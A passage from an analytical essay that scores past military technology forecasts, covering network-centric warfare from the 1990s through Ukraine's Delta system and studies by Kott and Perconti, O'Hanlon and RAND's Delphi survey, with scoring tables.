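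| Predator trial (1994) | Mid-1996 | 0.6 (1995) | Not forecast | Replaced pilots aboard; mattered more once armed |
| Pentagon testers: Predator not effective (2001) | None | No ratio | Not forecast | Right about its faults, wrong about its value |
| ALV on roads (1983) | 1985 and 1986 | Not the aim | 1.0 and 1.3, in tests | Mattered in a different job: civilian cars, indirectly |
| ALV across country at 10 km/h (1983) | 1989 | Not the aim | About 2.2, in tests | Changed little |
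| DARPA: reconnaissance by computer vision in changing surroundings (1983) | 1992 | Not the aim | At least 4.8 for a ground scout, rising | Changed little |
| Vision researchers: Kelly's dates too hard (1983) | None | Not the aim | No ratio | Right about the later milestones |
| Army: robots among its armoured vehicles (1985) | From 1991 | 6.7 for Ukraine's carts (2025) | At least 6.8, rising | Replaced some drivers and porters |
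| Congress: a third of deep-strike aircraft (2000) | 2010 | At least 2.6, rising | Not asked for | Changed little; drones mattered in surveillance |
| Congress: a third of ground combat vehicles (2000) | 2015 | At least 1.7, rising | Not asked for | Mattered in different jobs: bomb disposal and supply |

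## Joining sensors, commanders and weapons in one network

By 1958 SAGE had joined radars, computers and interceptors in one network, but it handled only air defense and one team controlled the whole design. In the 1990s American planners proposed to connect nearly all the rest of the armed forces, from satellites to infantry. They promised more from this than anyone had from the other parts of the automated battlefield, saying that a better-connected military would win wars quickly and with far fewer troops.

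### The revolution in military affairs

Soviet theorists had the idea first. Barry Watts of CSBA explains that they counted two technical revolutions in twentieth-century warfare, one brought by engines, aircraft and poison gas in the First World War and the other by atomic weapons and ballistic missiles after the Second. By the late 1970s they seemed to think a third had begun, which Marshal Ogarkov later described in *Red Star*. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that compares American military power with that of rivals, noticed their articles.

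After the Gulf War Andrew Krepinevich, then an Army officer in that office, assessed whether the Soviets had been right. He argued in *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich 2002, a reissue of his July 1992 text) that new technology produces a revolution only when armed forces also change how they fight and organise. By that standard, the United States had some of the equipment but had made few of the other changes. Andrew Marshall, the office's director, wrote in a foreword to the reissue that Krepinevich's work had "held up well over time".

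The 1992 text gave no date, but *Signs of a Revolution*, a 1995 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes the office's working hypothesis as a transformation of war over the next 20 to 50 years, or between 2015 and 2045. The editorial also notes that people used the rifle for sport for more than a century before it replaced the musket in armies.

Admiral William Owens, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to move faster. His introduction to Libicki and Johnson's *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge* (1995) described sensors, command systems and precision weapons that the Pentagon was already buying. He predicted that together they would form a "system of systems" that would let American forces understand nearly everything of military importance in the area where they were fighting. He wrote that the Pentagon could finish the work "early in the next century" if it accelerated.

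Owens listed the main criticisms and answered them, which few people on either side of this debate did:

- Opponents would adapt. He agreed, but expected the side with the network to learn faster.
- Hackers might break the network. He replied that it had spare parts and paths, so it would degrade slowly, and that computers and communications were becoming harder to attack.
- It would work only in a desert, against an incompetent enemy. He asked what other approach would do better in cities and jungles.
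- It ignored the "fog of war", the confusion and uncertainty of combat. He said the system would reduce the fog without removing it.

He added that the advantage would hold only as long as the United States had such a system and its opponent did not.

Publishers Weekly's review of his 2000 book, *Lifting the Fog of War*, describes him as optimistic about eliminating "fog and friction". Schrage (2001), in *War's Coming Digital Fog*, reviewed the book alongside Scott Snook's study of a 1994 accident in which two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of an American radar aircraft supervising the airspace had been tracking the helicopters on and off, so the data was in the network, but nobody acted on it.

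The Joint Chiefs adopted much of this thinking in *Joint Vision 2010*, published in 1996. By 2010, according to the passage quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Joint Vision*, American forces should be able to stop relying on massed troops and "achieve massed effects in other ways". *Joint Vision 2020*, published in 2000, was more cautious. It put doctrine, training and organisation above better equipment, and acknowledged that superior information would not eliminate the fog of war.

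### How the network would win

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka, a technical adviser to the Joint Staff, made the term "network-centric warfare" widely known in January 1998 with an article in the US Naval Institute's journal *Proceedings*. They started from business, where Wal-Mart's checkout scanners sent sales data straight to suppliers, who could restock a shop without waiting for an order. In their view, companies that shared information this way had become more efficient and had also shut out their competitors.

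Applied to war, the argument had four steps:

1. Ships, aircraft and ground units share what their sensors detect instead of keeping it to themselves.
2. Everyone therefore sees the same picture of the battlefield, which they called shared awareness.
3. Commanders decide faster. Subordinates who can see the picture and know what the commander wants can also coordinate with one another without waiting for orders, which the article called "self-synchronization".
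4. The enemy takes very heavy losses at the start, before it can carry out its plans, and finds its options closed. This was "lock-out".

The two men expected the gains to grow faster than the network. They cited Metcalfe's law, a computer-industry rule of thumb that a network's value rises with the square of the number of users. Going from 10 units to 100 would multiply the value by 100. The rule is generous because it counts every possible connection as equally useful. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and two colleagues argued in 2006 that value grows more like n log n, so the same expansion would multiply it by about 20.

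Cebrowski had already given their military examples to Congress in *Statement of Vice Admiral A. K. Cebrowski* (1997). In early 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the US Navy sent two carrier groups. The Seventh Fleet's staff planned the operation by e-mail and video conference instead of formal text messages. Its commander, Archie Clemins, said this cut planning time from days to hours, according to Route Fifty's *Oceans apart, Navy sailors see eye-to-eye via videoconferencing* (1998).

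The other example came from an analysis of HARM, a missile that homes in on air-defence radars. Analysts compared three versions of the same campaign. With existing equipment, HARM forced enemy crews to switch off their radars but destroyed few sites. With better digital equipment, it destroyed more, but too late to make much difference at the start. When a network linked HARM to other weapons, the enemy lost the most sites, and lost them early. Cebrowski told the committee that "these rates of change stop wars".

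Neither example supports that sentence. The Taiwan case is good evidence that staffs could plan faster, but it involved no combat. The HARM case was a calculation of how many air-defence sites would be lost, and it did not cover the political question of whether a government would give up after losing them. The claim spread anyway. *The Implications of Network-Centric Warfare for United States and Multinational Military Operations* (Kamradt and MacDonald, 1998), a Naval War College paper, included "forcing capitulation" among the doctrine's goals.

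### Two early critics

Within months T. X. Hammes, a Marine colonel, replied in *War Isn't A Rational Business* that an enemy can refuse to compete in the business you have chosen. Saddam Hussein had done so in February 1998, when he dispersed his forces, prepared to absorb an air attack and then agreed to weapons inspections at the last moment. The article Hammes was answering divided the network into grids for sensing, commanding and attacking, and he thought an enemy needed to defeat only one. Somali fighters had beaten the sensor grid in 1993 by blending into Mogadishu's population. Hammes also doubted that speed mattered as much as the article assumed. Israel had reacted faster than its opponents in Lebanon in 1982 and in the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, but they outlasted it.

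Thomas Barnett, a professor at the Naval War College, had more sympathy for the idea. In a January 1999 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, he compared lock-out to the old belief that bombing alone could bring a quick surrender, which war after war had disproved. He feared that commanders with fast computers would feel obliged to act fast, and could end up responding to their own signals because the enemy had not had time to answer. He also feared that they would be overwhelmed by data, and that senior officers would use it to interfere with junior ones. He argued that a networked force should consist of many cheap, expendable units, whereas the US Navy preferred a few expensive ones.

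Barnett was less perceptive about other countries. He thought only the United States could afford this kind of warfare, and had trouble imagining a serious threat from a small, poor state.

### Air combat with and without a data link

The best evidence for the early steps of the argument comes from fighter training in the mid-1990s. Pilots with only voice radio have to tell each other where they are and which enemy they are attacking. Link 16, a jam-resistant data link, shows the positions of friendly aircraft and the targets on every pilot's screen, so two pilots are less likely to attack the same target and leave another unattacked.

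*Network-Centric Operations Case Study*, a RAND monograph by Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues, analysed more than 12,000 sorties flown with and without the Link 16 data link. In daylight, pilots with only voice radio shot down 3.1 aircraft for each one they lost, and pilots with Link 16 shot down 8.1. At night the figures were 3.6 and 9.4. In both conditions, the ratio was about 2.6 times as high with Link 16.

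That is a large effect from a large sample, but air combat suits a network well because there are few aircraft and radar can detect most of them against an empty sky. Gonzales and colleagues recommended studying more complex missions. They were working for the Pentagon's Office of Force Transformation, which Cebrowski ran, though the training results predate the office.

Results from Army exercises were mixed. In March 1997 the Army sent a brigade with a new digital network to its desert training centre at Fort Irwin in California, to fight the resident force that plays the enemy. Pentagon testers found no convincing evidence that the brigade was deadlier, safer or faster than an ordinary one. A later RAND study of a brigade with Stryker armoured vehicles was much more favourable. The Stryker brigade lost about one soldier for each enemy soldier lost, while ordinary light infantry had lost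 about ten in a similar exercise. But the Stryker brigade also had new vehicles and more infantry, so nobody knows how much of the gain came from the network.

In the summer of 2002 the Pentagon held Millennium Challenge, a war game that cost about $250 million, partly to try out the new doctrine. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the imaginary enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier, which left little to intercept, and launched a surprise attack with missiles and small boats that sank 16 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. The organisers refloated the fleet and restricted what he could do next, because thousands of real troops were waiting to do their part. They also disputed whether the simulation had treated the boats realistically. Even so, they discarded the most informative result of the exercise, which had tested Owens's claim that the networked side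 would learn faster.

### Afghanistan and Iraq

The first wars fought with the new equipment seemed to confirm the predictions. In Afghanistan in late 2001, a few hundred American special forces passed exact target positions to bombers, and the Taliban government fell in about two months. AFCEA published an account describing this as a tenfold increase in information sharing over any earlier operation. In *Transforming Warfare*, an interview with the television series NOVA, Cebrowski described the new way of fighting as more moral than the one it was replacing.

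In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq with an American ground force less than half the size of the one used in 1991, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. The Army had fitted about 1,200 vehicles with Blue Force Tracker, which reported each vehicle's position by satellite every few minutes and showed the others' positions on a screen. Commanders could see most of their own columns on one map, whereas headquarters in earlier wars had tracked units by radio and grease pencil.

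The same map showed enemy units only if somebody had found them and typed them in. On 2 April a tank battalion under Lieutenant Colonel Ernest Marcone captured a bridge over the Euphrates south-west of Baghdad. He expected little resistance. He told *Technology Review* in 2004 that he faced three Iraqi brigades that night, with 25 to 30 tanks and at least 5,000 soldiers, and that he had received no warning of a force that size from sensors or headquarters. Divisions in the rear had much better information but could not get it to him, because the radio relays that carried large files worked only when vehicles stopped and put up antennas, and the advancing units kept moving.

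Marcone's battalion won anyway, because it had heavy tanks, good crews and air support.

Five days later H. R. McMaster, an Army officer who had commanded tanks in 1991 and later became President Trump's national security adviser, completed *Crack in the Foundation* (McMaster 2003) at the Army War College. He argued that the Pentagon's plans for the future rested on an unfounded assumption that American forces would have dominant knowledge of the enemy.

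Garstka drew a different lesson, judging by the Route Fifty headline *Net-centric approach proven in Iraq* (2004). A speaker in the Heritage Foundation's *Planning a Revolution* also presented the invasion as proof that American forces had adopted network-centric warfare. The Lexington Institute's *The Challenge and Promise of Network-Centric Warfare* supported the approach more cautiously, arguing that it had worked in both wars against much weaker forces.

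By April 2004, when Garstka's article appeared, insurgents were fighting American troops in several Iraqi cities. They had no radars to bomb or tank columns to track, a problem Hammes had described in 1998. About 140 Americans had died before President Bush declared major combat over on 1 May 2003, and nearly 4,500 had died by the time the troops left in 2011. In 2007 the United States had about 170,000 troops in Iraq, more than it had invaded with. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* also contrasts the army that lost quickly in 2003 with the opaque battlefield that followed. In Afghanistan, the Taliban returned to power in August 2021, 20 years after the campaign that Cebrowski had admired.

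### Lebanon, 2006

Israel had one of the most technically advanced militaries in the world when it went to war in Lebanon in July 2006, after Hezbollah captured two of its soldiers. Its chief of staff, Dan Halutz, was an air force general, and its new doctrine borrowed from American ideas about paralysing an enemy with precise strikes.

The first night was roughly consistent with the theory. Israeli intelligence had located many of Hezbollah's longer-range rocket launchers, and aircraft destroyed most of them. But Hezbollah also had thousands of short-range rockets, which a few men could hide in a house or an orchard and fire within minutes. It fired about 4,000 rockets in 34 days, including more than 200 on one of the last days. Its village fighters worked in small groups with stored supplies and standing instructions, so Israel could not stop them by cutting their communications.

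When Israel sent in ground troops, officers complained that their orders were so full of the new doctrine's jargon that they could not tell what to do. An Israeli government inquiry, the Winograd Commission, severely criticised the conduct of the war, and the public blamed commanders who had stayed at their screens in Israel.

The war is weaker evidence against Cebrowski than it may seem, because most Israeli ground units did not yet have a digital command network, and years of police work in the Palestinian territories had left them short of training for this kind of war. It is better evidence against the last step of his argument, since Israel did inflict heavy, precise damage at the start but its enemy went on fighting.

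### Future Combat Systems

The US Army made the largest attempt to build such a network. In 2003 it began developing Future Combat Systems, a family of crewed and robotic vehicles, drones and sensors, all linked by radio, for a new kind of brigade.

StrategyPage's *Armor* (2009) traces the programme to the end of the Cold War, when the Army decided that its future vehicles should be smaller and lighter. An Abrams tank weighs about 70 tons, much of it armour. The Army wanted vehicles under 20 tons, which a C-130 transport could fly to a war in days. Such a vehicle could not survive a hit from a tank gun, so instead of relying on heavy armour, its crew would have to know where the enemy was and fire first from a distance.

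If the information was incomplete, the crew had no other protection. Marcone had known almost nothing about the enemy at his bridge, but his tanks made up for it. Roadside bombs were an even worse problem, because drivers usually didn't find them until they set them off. As the Army learned from Iraq, it added armour, and the design weight rose to nearly 30 tons, too heavy for the original plan to fly the vehicles in.

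The network was also behind schedule. IEEE Spectrum's *US Army's Future Combat Systems Program Formally Terminated* reports that the planned software grew from 33.7 million lines at the start to 63.8 million by the end of 2007 and 114 million in 2009. After the contract was signed in 2003, General Peter Schoomaker, the Army's chief of staff, admitted that the programme had a 28 percent chance of success, though in public the Army called the risk manageable. GAO (2010) concluded that the Army had started without firm requirements, mature technology or a realistic cost estimate.

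The programme's expected cost passed $160 billion. Defense Secretary Robert Gates announced in April 2009 that he would stop it, and the Army formally cancelled it on 23 June. He objected mainly that the crewed vehicles did not reflect what troops had learned about close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan, and he also disliked having a single contract for the whole programme. He did not object to the network, and the Army tried to give parts of it to ordinary brigades.

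### The defenders' reply

Supporters of the doctrine explained most of these cases by saying that the armed forces had bought the equipment but kept their old habits. Cebrowski had already told Congress in 1997 that organisation and doctrine lagged behind technology and that all three had to change together. Nextgov's *DOD still working on change* (2002) reports his complaint that the Pentagon and Congress were debating which aircraft to build while "the real fight is over sensors". That same year he told senators that transformation was more about culture and behaviour than technology, a remark quoted in Nextgov's *Arthur K. Cebrowski, 1942-2005* (2005). *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a booklet from his Office of Force Transformation, called progress in the two wars "most encouraging" but said that a great deal of work remained.

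The reply fits some of the facts. The helicopters over Iraq in 1994 were on the radar crew's screens, and Marcone's superiors had information that he needed. Krepinevich had also made organisation part of his definition from the beginning, before the wars went badly.

The argument that an army must reorganise to benefit from a network is hard to test, because if a networked army loses, someone can always say that it had not changed enough. A fair test needs an army that has reorganised around shared information, and there wasn't one until 2022.

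### Ukraine's Delta

Ukrainian volunteers began building a shared map of the battlefield in the years after Russia's first attack in 2014, with some help from NATO. The defence ministry took over the system, called Delta, and the government formally adopted it in February 2023. It runs in a web browser on an ordinary phone, tablet or laptop. Drone crews, scouts, radar operators and analysts with satellite pictures add what they find, and units stream drone video through it. By 2025 Ukrainian forces were using it at every level, from headquarters to crews near the front.

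Delta is close to what Cebrowski asked for in 1997, when he said the Navy should buy "commercial state-of-the-shelf" equipment. It reached soldiers through Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and on consumer devices. Self-synchronisation also appeared, since a drone crew can post a target and any unit with a suitable weapon in range can attack it. Separate artillery software, also written by volunteers, matches targets to guns much as a taxi app matches passengers to cars, and its makers say it cut the time needed from about 20 minutes to one or two.

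*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 on a NATO exercise held in Estonia the previous spring. A team of about ten Ukrainians playing the enemy used drones and Delta to "destroy" 17 armoured vehicles and carry out 30 other strikes in half a day. The NATO troops had made little effort to hide, so the result reflects their habits as much as the software. Still, it is the kind of result the doctrine predicted when only one side has the network.

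Owens's condition explains most of what happened in the war in Ukraine. Ukraine benefited from Russia's poor communications in early 2022, when some Russian units used unencrypted radios. Russia then built its own links between drones and guns. The fighting slowed, and both armies' losses rose. Sharing information faster still helps each side, since an army that didn't would probably lose, but it no longer gives either much advantage over the other.

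Owens was wrong about hacking but partly right about resilience. An hour before the invasion, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukraine's military and others relied on, but Starlink replaced them within days. Because Ukraine had come to depend on one company, its drone units lost their connections along the whole front when Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours on 24 July 2025. The network failed suddenly rather than degrading slowly, as Owens had promised, but it recovered, whereas Hammes might have expected a permanent collapse.

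### The Pentagon's joint network

The United States has been trying since about 2019 to connect all its services and allies through Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. Each service builds its own system, and these systems are supposed to exchange data. In February 2024 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced that a first basic version was working.

*Defense Command and Control* (GAO, 2025), a report by Congress's auditors, found that after six years the services were working largely in isolation and without clear goals, an approach likely to deliver the capability late and inefficiently, "if at all". It recommended that the Pentagon set up a framework to guide spending and measure progress, share lessons, and identify the main obstacles. The Pentagon accepted two of the recommendations and part of the other.

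There has been some progress since then. *Joint force, allies make progress on command and control modernization* (2026), an article in the US military magazine The Watch, describes work to link the network with allied networks, including at a large Army exercise in the California desert. American commanders also used Maven, the targeting software described earlier, in the war with Iran. Maven gives staffs much of the picture that Owens wanted, but it does not give every ship, aircraft and battalion the same picture.

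This supports Cebrowski's explanation more than his forecast. The technology for sharing data has been commercially available for years, and a country at war with far less money than the United States has used it. The obstacle in the United States is still that the services buy separately, as it was when the Army and Air Force quarrelled over Assault Breaker.

### Short wars and small forces

The claim that networks would make wars short and decisive has held up much worse. An article in Military Strategy Magazine about a decade ago judged that the promised "fast, cheap, and decisive" form of war had obviously failed to appear. Drones led Wirtz (2025) to reopen the debate in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*. Gray, a strategist, had been one of the more patient sceptics. He studied claims of revolutionary change in war and emphasised war's political and social setting over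 its equipment.

Some wars support the optimists. Azerbaijan beat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days in 2020, using drones to find and destroy much of their armour. Israel and the United States did great damage to Iran in the twelve-day war of June 2025, with few losses, but another war with Iran began within a year, so the campaign was not decisive. In both wars the winning side had far better aircraft or drones than its opponent, as the United States had in 1991 and 2003. When the two sides were closer to equal, or one could hide among civilians, the war went on for years.

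### Scores

The table separates forecasts about sharing information from forecasts about winning wars.

| Forecast | Date given | Timing | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing information** | | | |
| Cebrowski and Garstka: shared picture and faster decisions (1998) | None | No ratio; own forces by 2003, the enemy's from 2022 | Helped people who kept the job |
| Owens: complete "system of systems" (1995) | Early in the century, if accelerated; read here as 2010 | At least 2.1, rising | Helped people who kept the job, in parts |
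| Future Combat Systems: first brigade ready (2003) | 2010 | At least 3.3, rising | Changed little |
| **Winning wars** | | | |
| *Joint Vision 2010*: massed effects without massed forces (1996) | 2010 | 0.5 for invading Iraq (2003); at least 2.1, rising, for a whole war | Smaller invasion force, larger occupation |
| Cebrowski and Garstka: early losses lock the enemy out (1998) | None | No ratio | Changed little, except against weak conventional armies |
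| Office of Net Assessment: a military revolution (1995) | 2015 to 2045 | 1.4 and 0.5 if the war in Ukraine counts (2022) | New ways of fighting, but no quick victories |
| **Critics** | | | |
| Hammes: enemies will hide or refuse that kind of war (1998) | None | No ratio | Right about insurgents; wrong that beating one grid brings down the whole |
| Barnett: cheap and many will suit networks best (1999) | None | No ratio | Right about that; wrong that only the United States could do it |

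## What studies of old military forecasts have measured

A few dozen famous predictions are too few and too selectively chosen to show how often military forecasters are right. Several researchers have instead collected old forecasts in bulk and calculated what share came true. For forecasts more than ten years ahead, the share ranged from 14 to 76 percent, and much of the gap comes from differences in how the researchers counted.

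### Eighty-one statements about 2020

Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described war in 2020, and found five specific enough to score. They were a magazine article, a think-tank report, O'Hanlon's book, a novel Ralph Peters wrote while he was an Army intelligence officer, and the findings of Army After Next, a project in which officers imagined the force of about 2025.

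Kott and Perconti drew 81 statements from these sources, including one that mortars would fire precision-guided rounds. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval or air systems, anything too secret to check, and anything as vague as the "growing role of information". Forecasters had often written that a machine was possible if research went well, and Kott and Perconti rewrote these statements as flat predictions that it would exist.

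Ten civilian Army scientists each marked the statements in the fields they knew. They gave 0 to a false statement, 1 to an entirely true one and a fraction to a partly true one. Each statement received between 4 and 10 marks, for a total of 637 marks. Where the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti used the prevailing mark instead of the average and gave extra weight to whoever knew the subject best.

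The final marks average 0.76, but they vary a good deal by subject:

| Subject | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and aircraft | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in sight | 0.50 |

The 38 statements on the first three subjects, which mostly concern information, average 0.87. The 43 on the other four, which mostly concern physical effects, average 0.65. To test whether chance could explain the difference, Kott and Perconti counted the statements marked at least half true. They found 36 of the 38 on information and 30 of the 43 on physical effects, a gap that chance would produce about 4 times in 1,000. If half marks count as failures, the counts fall to 32 and 27, and the probability rises to 35 in 1,000.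 Both calculations treat the statements as independent, but several describe much the same drone or network, so the true probabilities are probably somewhat higher.

### What the 0.76 depends on

The assessors accepted a finished system that had passed its tests by 2020, or one that was on sale or in use, even as an experiment, in any technologically advanced country. Kott and Perconti published the assessors' individual marks for three statements. Seven of nine assessors gave full marks to the prediction that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, and six of eight gave full marks to the prediction of an unmanned tank, gun or mortar. Experiments with such machines were enough to earn full marks. The self-driving scout that DARPA wanted by the early 1990s is still not widely used in war.

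Some of the statements also described things that had already worked, at least in tests, such as tracking by JSTARS, scouting by drones and submunitions that home in on tanks. The study gave these the same credit as predictions that required a major advance. If 20 of the 81 statements were of this kind and all earned full marks, the other 61 would average about 0.68.

The marking was harsh in other ways. The assessors removed the forecasters' caveats, which made some cautious predictions wrong. They marked some Army After Next forecasts by 2018, although those forecasts were for 2025. The list also includes contradictory predictions, which held the average down because they could not all be right. Peters and the magazine article expected aircraft with lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on aircraft or ground vehicles.

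The choice of assessors matters more for another of the study's figures. Kott and Perconti themselves judged that 72 of the 81 statements, or 89 percent, pointed in a promising direction for research. They counted a statement as a success if the field had made significant advances and was still receiving money. Perconti directed the Army Research Laboratory and Kott was its chief scientist, so their own institution helped decide what received money. The Pilot's Associate would have passed this test in 1989, two years before it became clear that nobody would finish it. The 89 percent is therefore weak evidence of foresight.

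The ten assessors had spent 20 to 30 years developing military technology, and outsiders might have been slower to call a prototype a success. However, there is no sign that the assessors favoured the Army, and people outside the Army might have known too little to judge. Nobody has reported a second set of marks from another group, such as infantry officers.

The average leaves out developments that nobody predicted, so a forecaster could score 1.0 by making only obvious predictions, such as that tanks will have engines. A fuller test would also measure the share of important developments that somebody had predicted. The five sources would do fairly well on that test in some areas. They described palm-sized drones for front-line troops and swarms of armed drones, and two of them predicted computer viruses that would attack remote networks. But none of the 81 statements describes soldiers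 buying drones from hobby shops, although Islamic State was dropping grenades from such drones in Mosul by early 2017.

Kott (2019) brought the result to a wider audience in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, writing that long-term military predictions are right "about 70-80 percent of the time". He left out most of the details behind this figure, including that a tested prototype in any country counted as a success.

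### O'Hanlon marks his own book

O'Hanlon took a different approach in his book of 2000. Instead of predicting particular machines, he rated how fast each of 29 technologies would advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant gains of up to a couple of tens of percent, "high" meant gains of perhaps 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant that armed forces could do important things they previously could not even attempt. In 2018 he went back over the list:

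| Rating in 2000 | Number | Kept in 2018 | Changed in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | None |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 down to moderate; robotics up to revolutionary |
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | Radar and missiles up to high |

He kept 19 of the 29 ratings, or 66 percent, but none of the eight "high" ones. The ratings that fell were for chemical and biological sensors, radio and laser communications, radio-frequency weapons, nonlethal weapons and biological weapons. His reasons for lowering the sensor ratings are typical. Around 2000, laboratories had promising ideas for detecting germs by their DNA and for identifying a gas cloud from a distance with a laser. By 2018 most detectors in the field still looked for one agent at a time, and a new American system needed up to 15 minutes to identify a narrow range of germs.

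Predicting "moderate" for all 29 technologies would have matched 24 of the 2018 verdicts, five more than O'Hanlon did, but would have missed computers and robotics, which changed war the most. A simple count of matches overrates cautious forecasts because it gives computer software and magnetic detectors the same weight.

O'Hanlon did all the grading himself, and he was sometimes lenient. He reported that infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as 20 years earlier, and that modern fighter engines typically had twice the thrust of the previous generation's. Both advances could rate at least "high" by his own definitions, but he left them at "moderate". He justified the aircraft rating by noting that the F-22's top speed is in the same range as that of the much older F-16, which is fair if speed is what matters. He also left rockets at "moderate", because the cost of reaching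 orbit had hardly changed since the Apollo programme. He added that reusable rockets might soon change this, and they have since done so.

O'Hanlon's forecasts based on physics have held up best. Some enthusiasts in the 1990s expected new sensors to make the oceans "transparent". He replied that light and radio waves rarely travel more than 100 to 200 metres through water and that sonar was a mature technology, and both points still hold.

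### Whether information technology is easier to foresee

The gap between information and physical technologies also appeared in an older set of forecasts. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and, according to Kott and Perconti, judged about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but less than about half in all other fields.

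Military entries on such a list are hard to score. Kahn and Wiener's entry on lasers covered measuring, communication, cutting, welding and destruction. By 2000 lasers did all of these jobs except destruction, as no armed force had a laser in regular service that could destroy a target. A generous judge could count the whole entry as correct, even though the military part was wrong.

O'Hanlon's ratings show the opposite pattern. He kept 6 of his 11 ratings (55 percent) for sensors, computers and communications, and 13 of 18 (72 percent) for weapons, vehicles and propulsion. With so few technologies, the difference could be due to chance, but it does not support the idea that information technology is easier to forecast.

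Albright's explanation can account for both patterns. He suggested that computers had already been getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. O'Hanlon could do the same in 2000, when a chip held about 10 million transistors. By 2015 it held over a billion. Engines also improved steadily, but more slowly. Car engines gained about a third in power for their size between 2000 and 2018, roughly the pace of the previous 25 years, and O'Hanlon's forecast of "moderate" progress was right. He was wrong about battlefield laser communications, where he had no established trend to extend.

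So steady trends probably make a technology predictable, whether or not it handles information. This fits DARPA's record in the 1980s, when parallel computers arrived only somewhat late and a general expert system never arrived. It also fits the scores that Kott and Perconti collected, in which command and control, which depends most on software to interpret events, scored lowest of the three information subjects.

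Kott goes further and argues that numbers may be easier to forecast than capabilities. He plotted weapons from the longbow to the modern tank by the energy each could direct at a target per second, divided by the weight of the whole system. The weapons fall near a single curve, along which this figure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that. If the curve holds, a comparable weapon in 30 years should have about four times the figure. However, the weapons are widely scattered around the curve, and fitting a curve to the past is easier than predicting with it. The curve also covers only weapons that fire directly at what the crew can see. Someone who used it in 2000 to forecast tank guns for 2025 might have been right about the guns and still not expected small drones, which carry little energy, to cause most of the casualties in Ukraine.

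Kott's other example is stronger. He says the Army should have predicted in the 1990s that the technology for Future Combat Systems was decades away. O'Hanlon more or less predicted this in his 2000 book. He saw nothing in the trends for engines or armour to suggest that light vehicles could replace the Abrams tank, and one of his statements in the set of 81 is that tanks would be no lighter. But the same set includes the Army After Next forecast that ground vehicles would be made of light materials and have far more speed and firepower. A general in 2003 could not have used the average of 0.76 to decide which forecast to believe. The trends in armour and engines would have helped him decide, but he could not have used them to foresee the problems with the programme's software.

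### RAND's Delphi survey

The Delphi method collects expert opinion without a meeting. In a meeting, people may give way to a persuasive speaker or to the majority, or defend a view because they have already stated it in public. Gordon and Helmer replaced the meeting with four questionnaires, spaced about two months apart:

1. Each expert suggests developments that may happen.
2. The organisers combine the suggestions into a list. Each expert estimates how likely every item is in each of several periods, and from this the organisers work out the year by which that expert thinks the odds are even.
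3. The organisers report where the group agrees and ask anyone who differs strongly to give reasons.
4. They circulate the minority's reasons without names, and the experts give their dates again.

One question for the automation panel was originally about when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers amounted to "never". The organisers changed it to when a machine would be able to understand a standard IQ test and score above 150. The median answer was then 1995, and the middle half of the answers fell between 1985 and 2025. In the last round, the organisers explained that "understand" meant answering questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. They also passed on a minority's argument that problems such as general pattern recognition would be solved within 20 years. The median moved to 1990, and the middle half narrowed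 to between 1984 and 2000.

Language models scored above 150 on verbal IQ tests in 2023. That year was inside the panel's earlier range but well outside its final one, so the extra round made the experts more confident and less accurate. The survey's forecast of "high-IQ machines" by 2000 was based on a fairly exact question, although the phrase sounds too vague to score.

When the organisers repeated a question, the range containing the middle half of the answers typically narrowed to five eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer were cautious about this result because the panels kept changing. In the automation panel, 42 percent of the members answered only one questionnaire and 15 percent answered all four, so some of the narrowing may have come from people dropping out.

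RAND's informal look back at the survey, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), lists correct forecasts such as automated translators and wrong ones such as the control of gravity, but gives no score. Armed forces were already training marine mammals to detect mines in 1964, she notes, so the weapons panel's submarine-hunting dolphins were less fanciful than they sound.

The table below scores ten of the survey's automation and weapons forecasts. For the last one, it uses the automation panel's date rather than the science panel's. The generous ratio uses the first real example, however limited, and the strict ratio uses the full capability described. Where the date is "by 1984" or "by 2000", the panel's median may have been earlier, so the ratio is a minimum. If something has not happened yet, its wait is counted up to 2026.

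| Forecast | Date | What happened | Generous ratio | Strict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers tracking all aircraft | 1974 | American control centres tracked the traffic they handled by 1975; many small aircraft are still outside the system | 1.1 | At least 6.2 |
| Accurate sorting of intelligence by computer | About 1974 | Igloo White did it for one road network in 1967; Maven did it for a region in 2024 | 0.3 | About 6 |
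| Automatic decisions in management and national planning | 1979 | Computers reordered shops' stock by the 1990s; they do not run national planning | About 2 | At least 4.1 |
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | By 1984 | The Air Force used rough translations by 1970; good ones came around 2016 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| Automated ground warfare | By 1984 | Arrived in part in 1991, more fully in 2022 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
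| Effective ground-launched defence against intercontinental missiles | By 1984 | An American system opened in 1975 and closed within months | 0.6 | At least 3.1 |
| Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers | By 1984 | The US Navy put a laser on one ship in 2014 | 2.5 | At least 3.1 |
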